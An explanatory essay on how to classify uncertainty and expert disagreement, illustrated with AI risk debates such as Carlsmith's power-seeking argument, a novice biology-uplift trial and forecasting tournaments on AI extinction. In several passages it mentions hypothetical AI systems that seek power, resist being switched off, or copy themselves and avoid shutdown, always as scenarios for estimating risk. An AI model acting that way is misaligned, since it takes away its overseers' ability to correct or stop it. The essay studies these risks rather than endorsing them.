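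The chain leaves out people who use AI to gain power for themselves, and misaligned AI that does damage without seeking power. It also misses some routes to the catastrophe it describes. For example, someone might build such a system out of curiosity even when there was no strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls the result a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the chain.

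He also warns that the number of premises can affect the answer. Someone reluctant to put any premise above 90% can't get an overall probability above 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% with six premises, but could reach 81% with two. A short argument has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

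Other writers have divided the same argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to its own set of claims, one of which is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. An expert who mainly doubts this claim would have a separate row for it under the review's division, but would have to include the doubt in a broader premise under Carlsmith's. Even people who broadly accept an argument may therefore need to agree on how to divide it before they can compare numbers.

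### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Later models cover narrower risks in more detail. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine, each for one kind of attack, such as ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Every model has the form

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

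To use invented figures, if 20 groups each made 50 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $300,000 of damage per success, the expected damage would be $6 million a year. The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities for each tactic the attackers need. The tactics come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. The team first estimated each factor for attackers without AI. Experts then judged how it would change if attackers had an AI system able to complete certain benchmark tasks.

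Nine cybersecurity specialists made these judgements for the ransomware model. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. This is evidence against the claim that most disputes are really about context or model structure, because once the specialists had a common model, they could disagree about particular parameters. However, the researchers supplied the model, and only nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, so people who would have rejected its structure may have chosen not to participate.

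For the other eight models, a language model produced the estimates instead of human experts. In the one case that both assessed, it estimated much smaller increases than the experts did, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The models also leave out several things that a critic might consider decisive:

- how defenders respond, including by using AI themselves
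- entirely new kinds of attack
- whether an AI company's safeguards keep attackers from using its system
- rare but enormous losses, which experts have to allow for implicitly in their averages

A specialist who expects defenders to adapt could lower the chance of success, but a reader would see only a different parameter and wouldn't know that she had a different causal model. The omission matters because attackers and defenders constantly adapt to each other, which soon makes models built on past data obsolete (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*).

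*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a larger Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The network can include defences explicitly, but in its standard form it can't represent feedback, such as attackers responding to a new defence. It also needs many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, unless the analyst makes simplifying assumptions.

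The report by Jackson and colleagues draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who reached no consensus on which kind of model suits which AI risk. They also thought that many current estimates might be lower bounds, because each model covers only a few scenarios. Specialists in cyberattacks have a common vocabulary in MITRE ATT&CK, but according to the report, no equivalent exists for biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control. Experts on AI risk therefore share at least part of a model for cyberattacks, but almost none for loss of control, where they disagree most about the causes.

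### What the EU's code of practice asks for

Developers have a practical reason to write such models. In July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. For each systemic risk that a developer identifies, it promises to:

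- develop scenarios, in whatever number and detail are appropriate
- model the risk with methods that are at least "state of the art", building on those scenarios
- estimate the probability and severity of the harm
- decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty

The code allows the estimate to be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. It also doesn't prescribe a common structure for the models, so two companies could both report a moderate risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks when one had modelled ransomware and the other attacks on power grids. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define state-of-the-art risk modelling and that experts do not agree on what it is. In *A call for better risk modelling*, Jan and Charbel argue that the best current methods have severe flaws and urge more people to work on them.

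The rule on safety margins is helpful for classification because it gives uncertainties a location without requiring a shared account of the causes. Developers must allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk (a system may become more capable after the assessment), about the assessment (tests may not bring out everything the system can do), and about the protections (someone may get around them). These are locations in a procedure that every signatory follows, rather than in a model of how a disaster would happen. Two companies with different causal models could therefore still use them to compare their doubts, although the comparison would be coarse.

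### Dividing a hundredfold gap

When two people do accept the same chain, they can work out how much each step contributes to their disagreement. Suppose Anna and Ben assess the risk that AI takes control from humanity, and each multiplies three probabilities:

| Step | Anna | Ben | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI that could take control | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 5% |
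| If they do, it seeks power in unintended ways | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 45% |
| If it does, people fail to stop it | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 50% |
| **Catastrophe** | **0.10** | **0.001** | **100** | **100%** |

The ratios multiply to give 100, so their logarithms add up, and the share of each step is

share = log(Anna's figure / Ben's figure) / log(100).

The second step accounts for about 45% of the gap on a log scale (log 8 / log 100). Completely settling what companies will build would still leave an eightyfold gap, so Anna and Ben should spend little time on that question.

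Without logarithms, the answer depends on whose estimate one starts from. Replacing Anna's 0.5 for the first step with Ben's 0.4 lowers her total from 0.10 to 0.08, about 20% of the difference between their totals. Replacing Ben's 0.4 with Anna's 0.5 raises his total from 0.001 to 0.00125, about 0.25% of the difference. With logarithms, the first step accounts for 5% of the difference in both cases. Murray and colleagues used the same method to compare attacks with and without AI, and found that none of their four factors was the main cause of the increase across all the models.

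The shares show where the gap arises but not why. Anna and Ben may have seen different experiments on power-seeking, or Ben may use the term only for a deliberate plan to take over while Anna includes any AI that resists being switched off. Carlsmith similarly warns that his own premises are so imprecise that people who disagree about one cannot be sure they mean the same thing. Anna and Ben should also be estimating conditional probabilities. If Ben's 0.05 for the third step is low because he doubts that AI would seek power, he has counted that doubt twice.

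### When one assessor rejects the chain

Now suppose that Ben never accepted the three steps. He thinks of AI as a tool that doesn't seek anything, and worries about a failure in automated infrastructure. He puts the chance of such a failure at 2%, and the chance that civilisation never recovers from it at 5%. His total is still 0.001, a hundredth of Anna's, but his calculation includes none of her steps.

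An interviewer could ask him to fill in Anna's chain anyway. If all she requires is that his answers multiply to his total, many sets of numbers will do:

| Figures attributed to Ben | Building it | Seeking power | Failing to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.05, 0.05 | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.005 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 35% | 30% | 35% |

The shares now reflect the interviewer's choice of numbers, not Ben's beliefs. If Ben instead answers each question honestly, his figures won't multiply to 0.001, because his total estimates the risk from a different route to disaster. If he answers zero for power-seeking, the logarithm is undefined.

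They can recover part of the comparison by drawing a larger diagram with both routes. Suppose Anna agrees with Ben about infrastructure, and Ben gives 0.4, 0.0001 and 0.5 for her three steps. If they count each catastrophe under only one route, the totals are:

| | AI takes control | Infrastructure fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| Ben | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0.00102 |

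Almost all of the difference comes from the first route. The gap within that route is now 5,000-fold, and about 97% of it comes from whether AI would seek power. That disagreement belongs under model structure in the matrix, as expected from the original argument, because Ben is in effect saying that the cause doesn't exist when he gives it 0.0001. But the entry is now about a specific cause, so Anna and Ben know what to argue about. Anna also found a risk she had left out by doing the exercise.

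Jackson and colleagues favour keeping several models and comparing their results. They suggest that analysts could average the results, as weather forecasters do when they weight each model by its past accuracy. That would be unwise here because the simple average of Anna's and Ben's original totals is about 0.05, which neither of them believes, and nobody can weight their models by past accuracy when the catastrophes in question have never happened. Their other suggestion, to check whether the models rank the possible precautions in the same order, is better. Anna and Ben might both rank reliable manual controls for power grids highly, although they expect different things to go wrong.

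The larger diagram works only if Ben accepts its questions. He may think "seeking power" has no clear meaning when people apply it to software. In that case, 0.0001 misrepresents his view, and it would be more accurate to leave the cell blank and record that he disputes the term.

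## Data, model, definition or value

Most entries in a Walker matrix record uncertainties, but a note that someone disputes a term records a disagreement. A disagreement requires at least two people, and they can disagree even when each is certain. One person can be uncertain alone, and two people can be uncertain about the same thing without disagreeing.

### Uncertain together, certain and opposed

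Economists can study the difference between disagreement and uncertainty because a few surveys ask forecasters for both a best estimate and the probabilities of various outcomes. *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2015) defines disagreement as the spread of the forecasters' best estimates and uncertainty as the width of each forecaster's own probability distribution.

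All four combinations are possible. Suppose two economists forecast next year's inflation:

| | Both confident (standard deviation 0.2 points) | Both unsure (standard deviation 1.5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar forecasts: 2.4% and 2.6%** | Certain and agreed. Combined spread: 0.2 | Uncertain together. Combined spread: 1.5 |
| **Different forecasts: 1% and 4%** | Certain and opposed. Combined spread: 1.5 | Uncertain and opposed. Combined spread: 2.1 |

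The combined spread is the standard deviation of the two distributions averaged together. The average forecast is 2.5% in every cell. Someone who saw only the average and the combined spread could not tell economists who share the same uncertainty from economists who are certain but disagree.

In practice, disagreement is a poor guide to uncertainty. The European Central Bank has surveyed forecasters every quarter since 1999. According to Liberty Street Economics, disagreement among their year-ahead inflation forecasts had essentially no correlation with their average uncertainty up to 2013. After the financial crisis, disagreement fell back to about its old range, but uncertainty stayed nearly 50% higher than before.

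*A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (Rich and Tracy, 2018) found the same for individual forecasters, and for growth and unemployment as well as inflation. Forecasters' uncertainty depended largely on who they were, while their disagreement depended more on the date. The canola experts likewise each tended to rate everything at about the same level of uncertainty. However, Rich and Tracy cite a British study in which the two measures rose together at the start of the crisis, so a sudden large increase in disagreement may still be a useful warning.

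Agreement can even grow as people know less. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models forecasters who all rely on old information and so fall back on the same long-run average. Their forecasts converge while each forecaster becomes less certain.

### Four kinds of disagreement and a test for each

Suppose two city councillors, Clara and David, disagree about whether to ban rental scooters. Each is in effect working out

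value of an option = Σ P(outcome | option, D, M) × V(outcome),

where D is what people have observed, M is the model for inferring what will happen, and V is how good or bad each outcome is. Clara and David may differ in any of these, or use the same word for different things:

| Kind | What they dispute | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What people observed | If both accepted the same record of observations so far, would the dispute end? | Clara trusts hospital records, David the rental company's reports |
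| Definition | What a word covers | If they replaced the word with two separate ones, would nothing be left to dispute? | "Dangerous" means injuries per kilometre to Clara and per trip to David |
| Model | How to infer beyond the observations | With the same record and the same words, do they still expect different things? | David expects injuries to fall as riders gain experience |
| Value | What matters, or how much | If they stipulated every fact, including what each option would lead to, would they still choose differently? | Clara minds injuries more, David cares more about cheap transport |

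The data test needs the words "so far" because new observations can also end a model disagreement. This year's records can't show whether David was right about experience, but next year's injury count might.

The tests work only if the parties can find a sentence that one accepts and the other rejects. Koçak and colleagues looked for such contradictions in their collection of podcast interviews by pairing optimistic conclusions about AI with pessimistic ones. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, but in only 26% of those on AI and human relationships. Many apparent opponents on relationships were therefore making claims that one person could consistently believe. If people can't find a contradiction but still feel opposed, the problem may be ambiguity, and they need to agree on a question before applying the tests.

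### Replacing the disputed word

The test for definitions comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, published in 2011. He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. His method has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still dispute, and whose truth or falsity would settle at least part of the original dispute.
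3. If they find one, they disagree about more than words. If they don't, the dispute was probably only verbal.

A quick way to check whether a dispute is verbal is to give each side's meaning its own label. Suppose scooters and bicycles both cause 10 serious injuries per million trips, but the average trip is 2 km by scooter and 4 km by bicycle. Scooters then cause 5 injuries per million kilometres and bicycles 2.5. Clara says scooters are more dangerous, meaning per kilometre, and David denies it, meaning per trip. If they accept all these figures and have nothing else to argue about, their dispute is verbal.

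Another pair of councillors could argue over the same sentence because they had seen different injury records. Chalmers therefore classifies disputes between particular people, not sentences or topics. He also points out that people can agree only verbally. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* may contain an example. It reports that 78% of the 111 AI experts surveyed thought that people who do technical work on AI should worry about catastrophes. Many of the experts did not know certain ideas from safety research, so they may have had different catastrophes in mind.

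A verbal dispute can still be important. If a city's law bans any vehicle "more dangerous than a bicycle", whether people can rent scooters depends on what the phrase means. Chalmers also makes an exception for languages with too few words. If "good" were the only moral word, banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Failing to find a substitute for a basic moral word therefore does not prove that a dispute is verbal.

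### Disputes about method

Weinberger and Bradley (2020) write in *Making Sense of Non-Factual Disagreement in Science* that scientists often don't know what they disagree about. Sometimes replacing one term with two is enough to clear up the confusion. For example, whether lowering cholesterol prevents heart disease has no single answer, because one type (LDL) raises the risk and another (HDL) lowers it.

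Weinberger and Bradley's main case is harder. Epidemiologists who study the effect of a treatment usually assume that it doesn't matter how people came to receive it. Some say this assumption may be false. For instance, a job-training course may help someone who volunteers but not someone who is forced to attend and resents it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl replies that a good causal model would include the resentment, and that the supposed assumption then follows as a theorem. Both sides accept that resentment could stop the course from helping. Weinberger and Bradley conclude that the two sides disagree about which research strategy is more fruitful.

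This is closest to a model disagreement, but it doesn't quite pass the test, because the two sides might predict the same result for any particular course. There is also no obvious compromise between them, as there would be between two estimates of a number.

### Published typologies of disagreement

In *Patterns of Conflict About Risky Technologies*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1984) collected 162 cases of disputes about technology and described six levels of conflict, from purely factual to purely value-laden. Disputes about drugs and consumer products were mainly factual, while those about nuclear power and genetic engineering were extremely value-laden. A single scale is convenient for choosing how to manage a conflict, but it suggests that a dispute becomes less factual as it becomes more about values. People may disagree strongly about both.

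A newer typology lists ten causes of disagreement between experts. Deroover, Knight and colleagues (2022), in *Why do experts disagree?*, developed it from the literature and interviews, with examples from nutrition. Some of the causes match the four kinds fairly well:

- **Data:** experts don't all have access to the same evidence.
- **Definition:** it may be unclear whether studies of alcohol apply to wine, or what counts as "health".
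- **Model:** experts give different weight to different types of study, or structure the problem differently.

Other causes, such as competence and financial interests, explain why people disagree but not what they disagree about. An expert paid by a winery might dispute the data, the model or the definition of moderate drinking. Deroover and colleagues also include the randomness of the world, but randomness doesn't create a dispute by itself, since two people can agree on the odds of a dice roll.

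The University of Technology Sydney's *Even experts disagree over whether social media is bad for kids* (2025) applies a similar framework to a current dispute. It notes that people mean different things by a "ban", that researchers often lack full access to the companies' data, and that there are few causal or long-term studies. These could lead to disagreements about definitions, data and models respectively, and each needs a different remedy.

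Koçak and colleagues' categories come closest to the four kinds, separating facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. Forecasts and causal beliefs both go beyond what people have observed, so they count as model disagreements here. In the debate on existential risk, 40% of the basic points of disagreement were about causal beliefs, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and 11% about values, which leaves about 4% for definitions. For AI and human relationships, about a third were about values, although that sample was small.

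The 4% may be too low. The language models that did the sorting searched for incompatible claims about the same proposition, so they first had to classify two speakers as meaning the same thing. Speakers also left about 40% of their premises about definitions and values unstated, compared with under 10% of their factual ones. Asking people the test questions directly, where possible, is probably more reliable.

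### How far the older categories translate

Someone who already has a completed Walker matrix or a set of pedigree scores can use some of it to classify a dispute:

| Older category | Kind of disagreement | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Mostly data | A future input, such as rainfall in 2050, depends on a model |
| Parameters | Mostly data | Borrowing a value from another place is an inference |
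| Model structure | Model | Disputed definitions of variables may also appear here |
| Context | Definition, value or framing | The entry doesn't show which |
| Outcome | None of its own | It combines the others |
| Level | None | People can agree or disagree at any level |
| Nature: epistemic or variability | None | Two people can share either |
| Nature: ambiguity (added in 2010) | Framing | It doesn't show whether the framings differ in words, values or both |
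| Pedigree | None | It helps explain why a data dispute lasts |
| Scores for value-ladenness | Possibly value | They show room for values, not a dispute about them |

Two engineers who both classify the behaviour of a river bed as recognised ignorance agree about it, but if one of them calls it statistical uncertainty instead, they disagree, probably about whether the evidence justifies a probability. That is a model disagreement, and it appears only when someone compares the two matrices. The same is true if one engineer classifies an uncertainty as variability and the other as epistemic, although they may only be using the terms differently.

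Pedigree scores are useful once people know their dispute is about data. Hospital records miss riders who went to their own doctor, and company reports miss riders who never complained. Both sources would get mediocre scores, so neither Clara nor David has a strong reason to give way. But weak evidence can also prolong a disagreement about models, so people can't tell from the scores which kind of disagreement they have. A low proxy score is at most a clue that the two sides are measuring different things.

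### Facts and values are entangled

Sorting disputes in this way seems to assume that people can separate facts from values, which many philosophers doubt. In *Disagreement and Values in Science*, Ward gives the example of a macaque that hides food where another monkey can't see it. Some psychologists think the simplest explanation is a learned habit. Others think it is simpler to suppose that monkeys have minds like those of their human relatives. Both sides value simplicity but interpret it differently, and their views about the moral status of animals may influence which interpretation they prefer.

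Scientists also differ over how much to demand of a theory. In a survey that Ward discusses, 48% of natural scientists agreed that a theory must not conflict with any of the relevant data, and 44% disagreed. Ward finds it hard to deny that moral and political values sometimes affect such choices.

That is probably right, but values can cause a dispute that isn't about values. If the psychologists could learn what the macaque was thinking, their dispute about its behaviour would end. They have a model disagreement, even if their feelings about animals helped to produce it.

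The objection is stronger when a value is built into a measure. *Science, Values, & Risk* points out that how deaths are measured can make a technology look more or less risky. Similarly, scooters are twice as dangerous as bicycles per kilometre but equally dangerous per trip. Both figures are facts, though which one the council should act on depends partly on its goals. Replacing "dangerous" separates the factual question from the value judgement and makes the judgement easier to see.

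Many disputes will therefore contain more than one kind of disagreement. When Koçak and colleagues compared Sam Altman of OpenAI with the investor Ray Dalio, both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They differed on two causal questions, whether the gains would be widely shared and whether the labour market would correct itself. They also differed on two questions of value, whether the change was desirable on balance and whether it called for urgent action.

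### The order of the tests can change the answer

Suppose that Clara and David agree that the scooters bring benefits worth €1 million a year. Clara thinks they cause 40 serious injuries a year and counts each as a loss of €50,000. David thinks they cause 10 and counts each as €10,000. The total harm could then be any of four figures:

| | 40 injuries a year | 10 injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| **€50,000 each** | €2 million: ban (Clara's view) | €0.5 million: keep |
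| **€10,000 each** | €0.4 million: keep | €0.1 million: keep (David's view) |

How Clara and David classify their disagreement depends on the order of the tests and on how the facts turn out. If they start with the data and find 10 injuries, the dispute ends and they will call it a data disagreement. If they find 40, they will still disagree. If they start with values instead and Clara accepts David's €10,000, the dispute also ends, but they will call it a value disagreement.

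Settling definitions first makes sense because the other tests assume that both people mean the same thing by "serious injury". After that, no order is uniquely correct, and it is better to apply each test to the original dispute and fill in the whole table. Here the table shows that the case for a ban requires both Clara's count and something close to her valuation. It is sensible to check the count first, because that may be easier than changing anyone's values, and a low count would make their difference in values irrelevant to the decision. The method becomes laborious if they differ in more ways, since four differences would give 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

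Koçak and colleagues deal with part of this problem by calling a disagreement derivative if it would disappear once another was settled. Four disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy derived from a single one about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The researchers' method allows several independent disagreements in one dispute, so nobody has to assign the dispute to a single kind. But they used language models to judge which disagreements would disappear, and LeCun and Yampolskiy might answer differently.

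### Calling an opponent's view "a value" can be a tactic

People can use a classification to avoid an argument. One expert told Deroover and colleagues that attributing a disagreement to motivation gives people a "direct strategy to dismiss this point". David could say that Clara simply dislikes risk instead of looking at her hospital records. Conversely, someone who expects to lose a vote can describe a value disagreement as a shortage of data and ask for another study.

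"Merely verbal" is an equally convenient label. Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that this diagnosis seems to imply that people should stop arguing. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* therefore places a heavy burden of proof on anyone who applies it to a careful debate.

Avoiding the word "value" altogether would be a mistake, because experts sometimes present their values as expertise. In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva considers this the most important danger of relying on them. It is fairer to have both sides answer the same tests for themselves before new evidence arrives. On the figures above, David would support a ban if there were more than 100 serious injuries a year, and Clara would support one above 20. Once both have written down their numbers, David can't claim that only Clara's view depends on values, and both know they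 will disagree about the ban if the count falls between 20 and 100.

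## Three AI risk disputes put through the schemes

Clara and David could answer the tests themselves, but an outsider classifying a dispute about AI usually has to rely on what the two sides have published, which another analyst may read differently. The pedigree scores, matrix entries and kinds of disagreement below are illustrative judgements made in this way, not the researchers' own.

### Whether AI helps novices towards biological weapons

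Some biosecurity researchers worry that AI could give untrained people the skills to make a biological weapon. They point out that the best models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Doubters reply that laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement, which are hard to learn from text.

AI companies have to take a position, because their safety policies set thresholds for this risk. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds, for non-novel chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

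*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on novices. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group, of 76, could use the internet but not AI. The other, of 77, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

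The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. The team also monitored partial progress through 22 stages, and the share of people who reached a given stage was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. In an analysis planned after the trial, the team pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

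AI may still help despite this result. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted rates of 12% and 27%, a ratio of 2.25, which is still inside the range. So they may have been right about how much AI would help, even though they were badly wrong about how many novices would succeed.

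In NUSAP form, the numeral is 1.42, the unit is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and the spread is 0.74 to 2.62. The assessment should mention that the figure may be too low for current models, which have improved since 2025. It should also mention that the figure may be too high for novices using public models, because safety filters might prevent them from getting as much help as the participants got.

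The pedigree depends on the question that people want the evidence to answer. These scores are out of 4:

| Criterion | Trial: did mid-2025 models help with these tasks? | Trial: do late-2026 models help towards a weapon? | Written tests: do late-2026 models help towards a weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Empirical basis | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Method | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Validation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
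| **Strength** | **0.75** | **0.56** | **0.50** |

The trial gets 3 for empirical basis because only nine people completed the core tasks. It gets 1 for validation because earlier laboratory studies were tiny or short. Its proxy score falls from 4 to 1 for the question about weapons, because Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project. They say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk.

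The strengths of 0.56 and 0.50 are too close to favour either side. The proxy row is more useful because it shows that each side's evidence has the same weakness for a different reason. The trial tested real laboratory work but with old models, while written tests can cover new models but involve no laboratory work. Repeating the trial with current models would help, but it would probably raise the proxy score to no more than 2, because the participants still wouldn't be making a weapon.

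A second analyst could give the trial a 2 for proxy, arguing that anyone who fails at these tasks would also fail to build a weapon. She could also take a point off for method, because two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, each had a representative on the advisory board. The representatives advised on the design but had no authority over it.

This dispute looks most like a model disagreement. Both sides can accept every figure from the trial and still expect different things from current AI systems, because they draw different inferences from written tests and older experiments.

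A second analyst could reasonably call it a disagreement about definitions. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful help for a novice. They estimate a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, which would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 8.7%. Officials might disagree about whether that increase counts as meaningful help.

The dispute may also involve values. Anthropic's judgement about the lower threshold doesn't contradict the trial, because a company that can't show a model is safe can treat it as dangerous. Someone who wants proof of harm before acting will find the same trial reassuring.

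### The gap between concerned and sceptical forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, published by the Institute in 2024) describes a smaller study from April and May 2023 that tried to find out why. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two subject experts) and eleven were concerned about AI. The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the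 gap between the groups can't be used to estimate how much experts in general disagree.

The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave more weight to such arguments, and often started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their median forecasts were:

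| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio of higher to lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% | 250 |
| The same (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| AI surpasses people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 1.02 |
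| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse of the economy or population lasting at least a million years. The severe harms in the last row also included halving the population and making people's lives very unhappy.

Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts of existential catastrophe, but three of them attributed the change to policy responses to AI. This lack of persuasion is fairly normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars asked about their own collaborations said that beliefs had changed.

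Both groups strongly expected powerful AI this century (fourth row of the table), so doubts about whether anyone will build it explain almost none of the gap. If a catastrophe requires such AI, its chance once the AI exists is roughly 0.12/90 ≈ 0.13% for the sceptics and 20/88 ≈ 23% for the concerned, which is still a ratio of about 170. This calculation is rough because the medians for different questions may come from different people.

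Rosenberg and colleagues list four main differences in what the groups expected. They and the choice of outcome could go in the matrix as follows:

| Point of difference | Location |
|---|---|
| How long AI will take to far exceed people in every relevant field | Parameter |
| How often AI will develop goals that might lead to extinction | Parameter, or model structure for someone who rejects the idea |
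| Whether killing everyone will remain difficult for advanced AI | Model structure |
| How well society will respond | Input, with strategic and reflexive uncertainty |
| Which outcome to forecast, and by when | Context |

Timing seems to matter a lot. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. This may explain why the groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. But the thousand-year question also covered a wider set of harms, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of including more harms.

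The level of uncertainty is less helpful. Scenario uncertainty is a fairer label for both groups than statistical uncertainty, although everyone gave a probability, which suggests the latter. Recognised ignorance would be defensible too. One concerned participant called her forecast a very rough estimate, and a sceptic said that long-term forecasts of this kind were very unreliable. Most evidence about forecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within two years.

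Some critics reject the numbers altogether. In *The problem with P(doom)*, a column about an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%, Harford (2026) mocked the practice of making up a number. If nobody can justify a probability, the sceptics' 0.12% is as unjustified as the concerned group's 20%.

Later surveys show how views have developed, although they don't repeat the 2023 experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute launched a regular panel in November 2025 with 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. These shares are for all the questions combined, so they may not hold for extinction.

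By spring 2026 the panel's experts and superforecasters had similar expectations about AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, if it arrives this century. The panel defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

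In May and June the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median as 5% by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives it as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The speed of progress therefore changes the median about fivefold, far less than the gap between the 2023 groups, although the two sets of forecasts concern different outcomes. In their written reasons, forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act in time, which is again a question about how society responds.

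Forecasts from AI models also differ. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, their estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Events so far have not settled the dispute. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. But accuracy across all 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk.

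This dispute is best classified as a model disagreement, since the two groups could look at the same record and still expect different futures. Their best near-term question was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

A second analyst could call it ambiguity, because the groups start from such different views of how the world works. Definitions matter as well. A reader of a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute commented that they broadly shared the concerned group's estimates but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes. But a broader definition doesn't close the gap. Moving from existential catastrophe to the death of 60% of humanity cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates to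 32, while the difference rises to 31 percentage points.

Definitions matter even more when people compare surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. The experts on the forecasting panel put it at 0.3%. In the first survey, a catastrophe meant a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while for the panel it meant the deaths of 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people. These figures alone don't show that the two sets of experts disagree.

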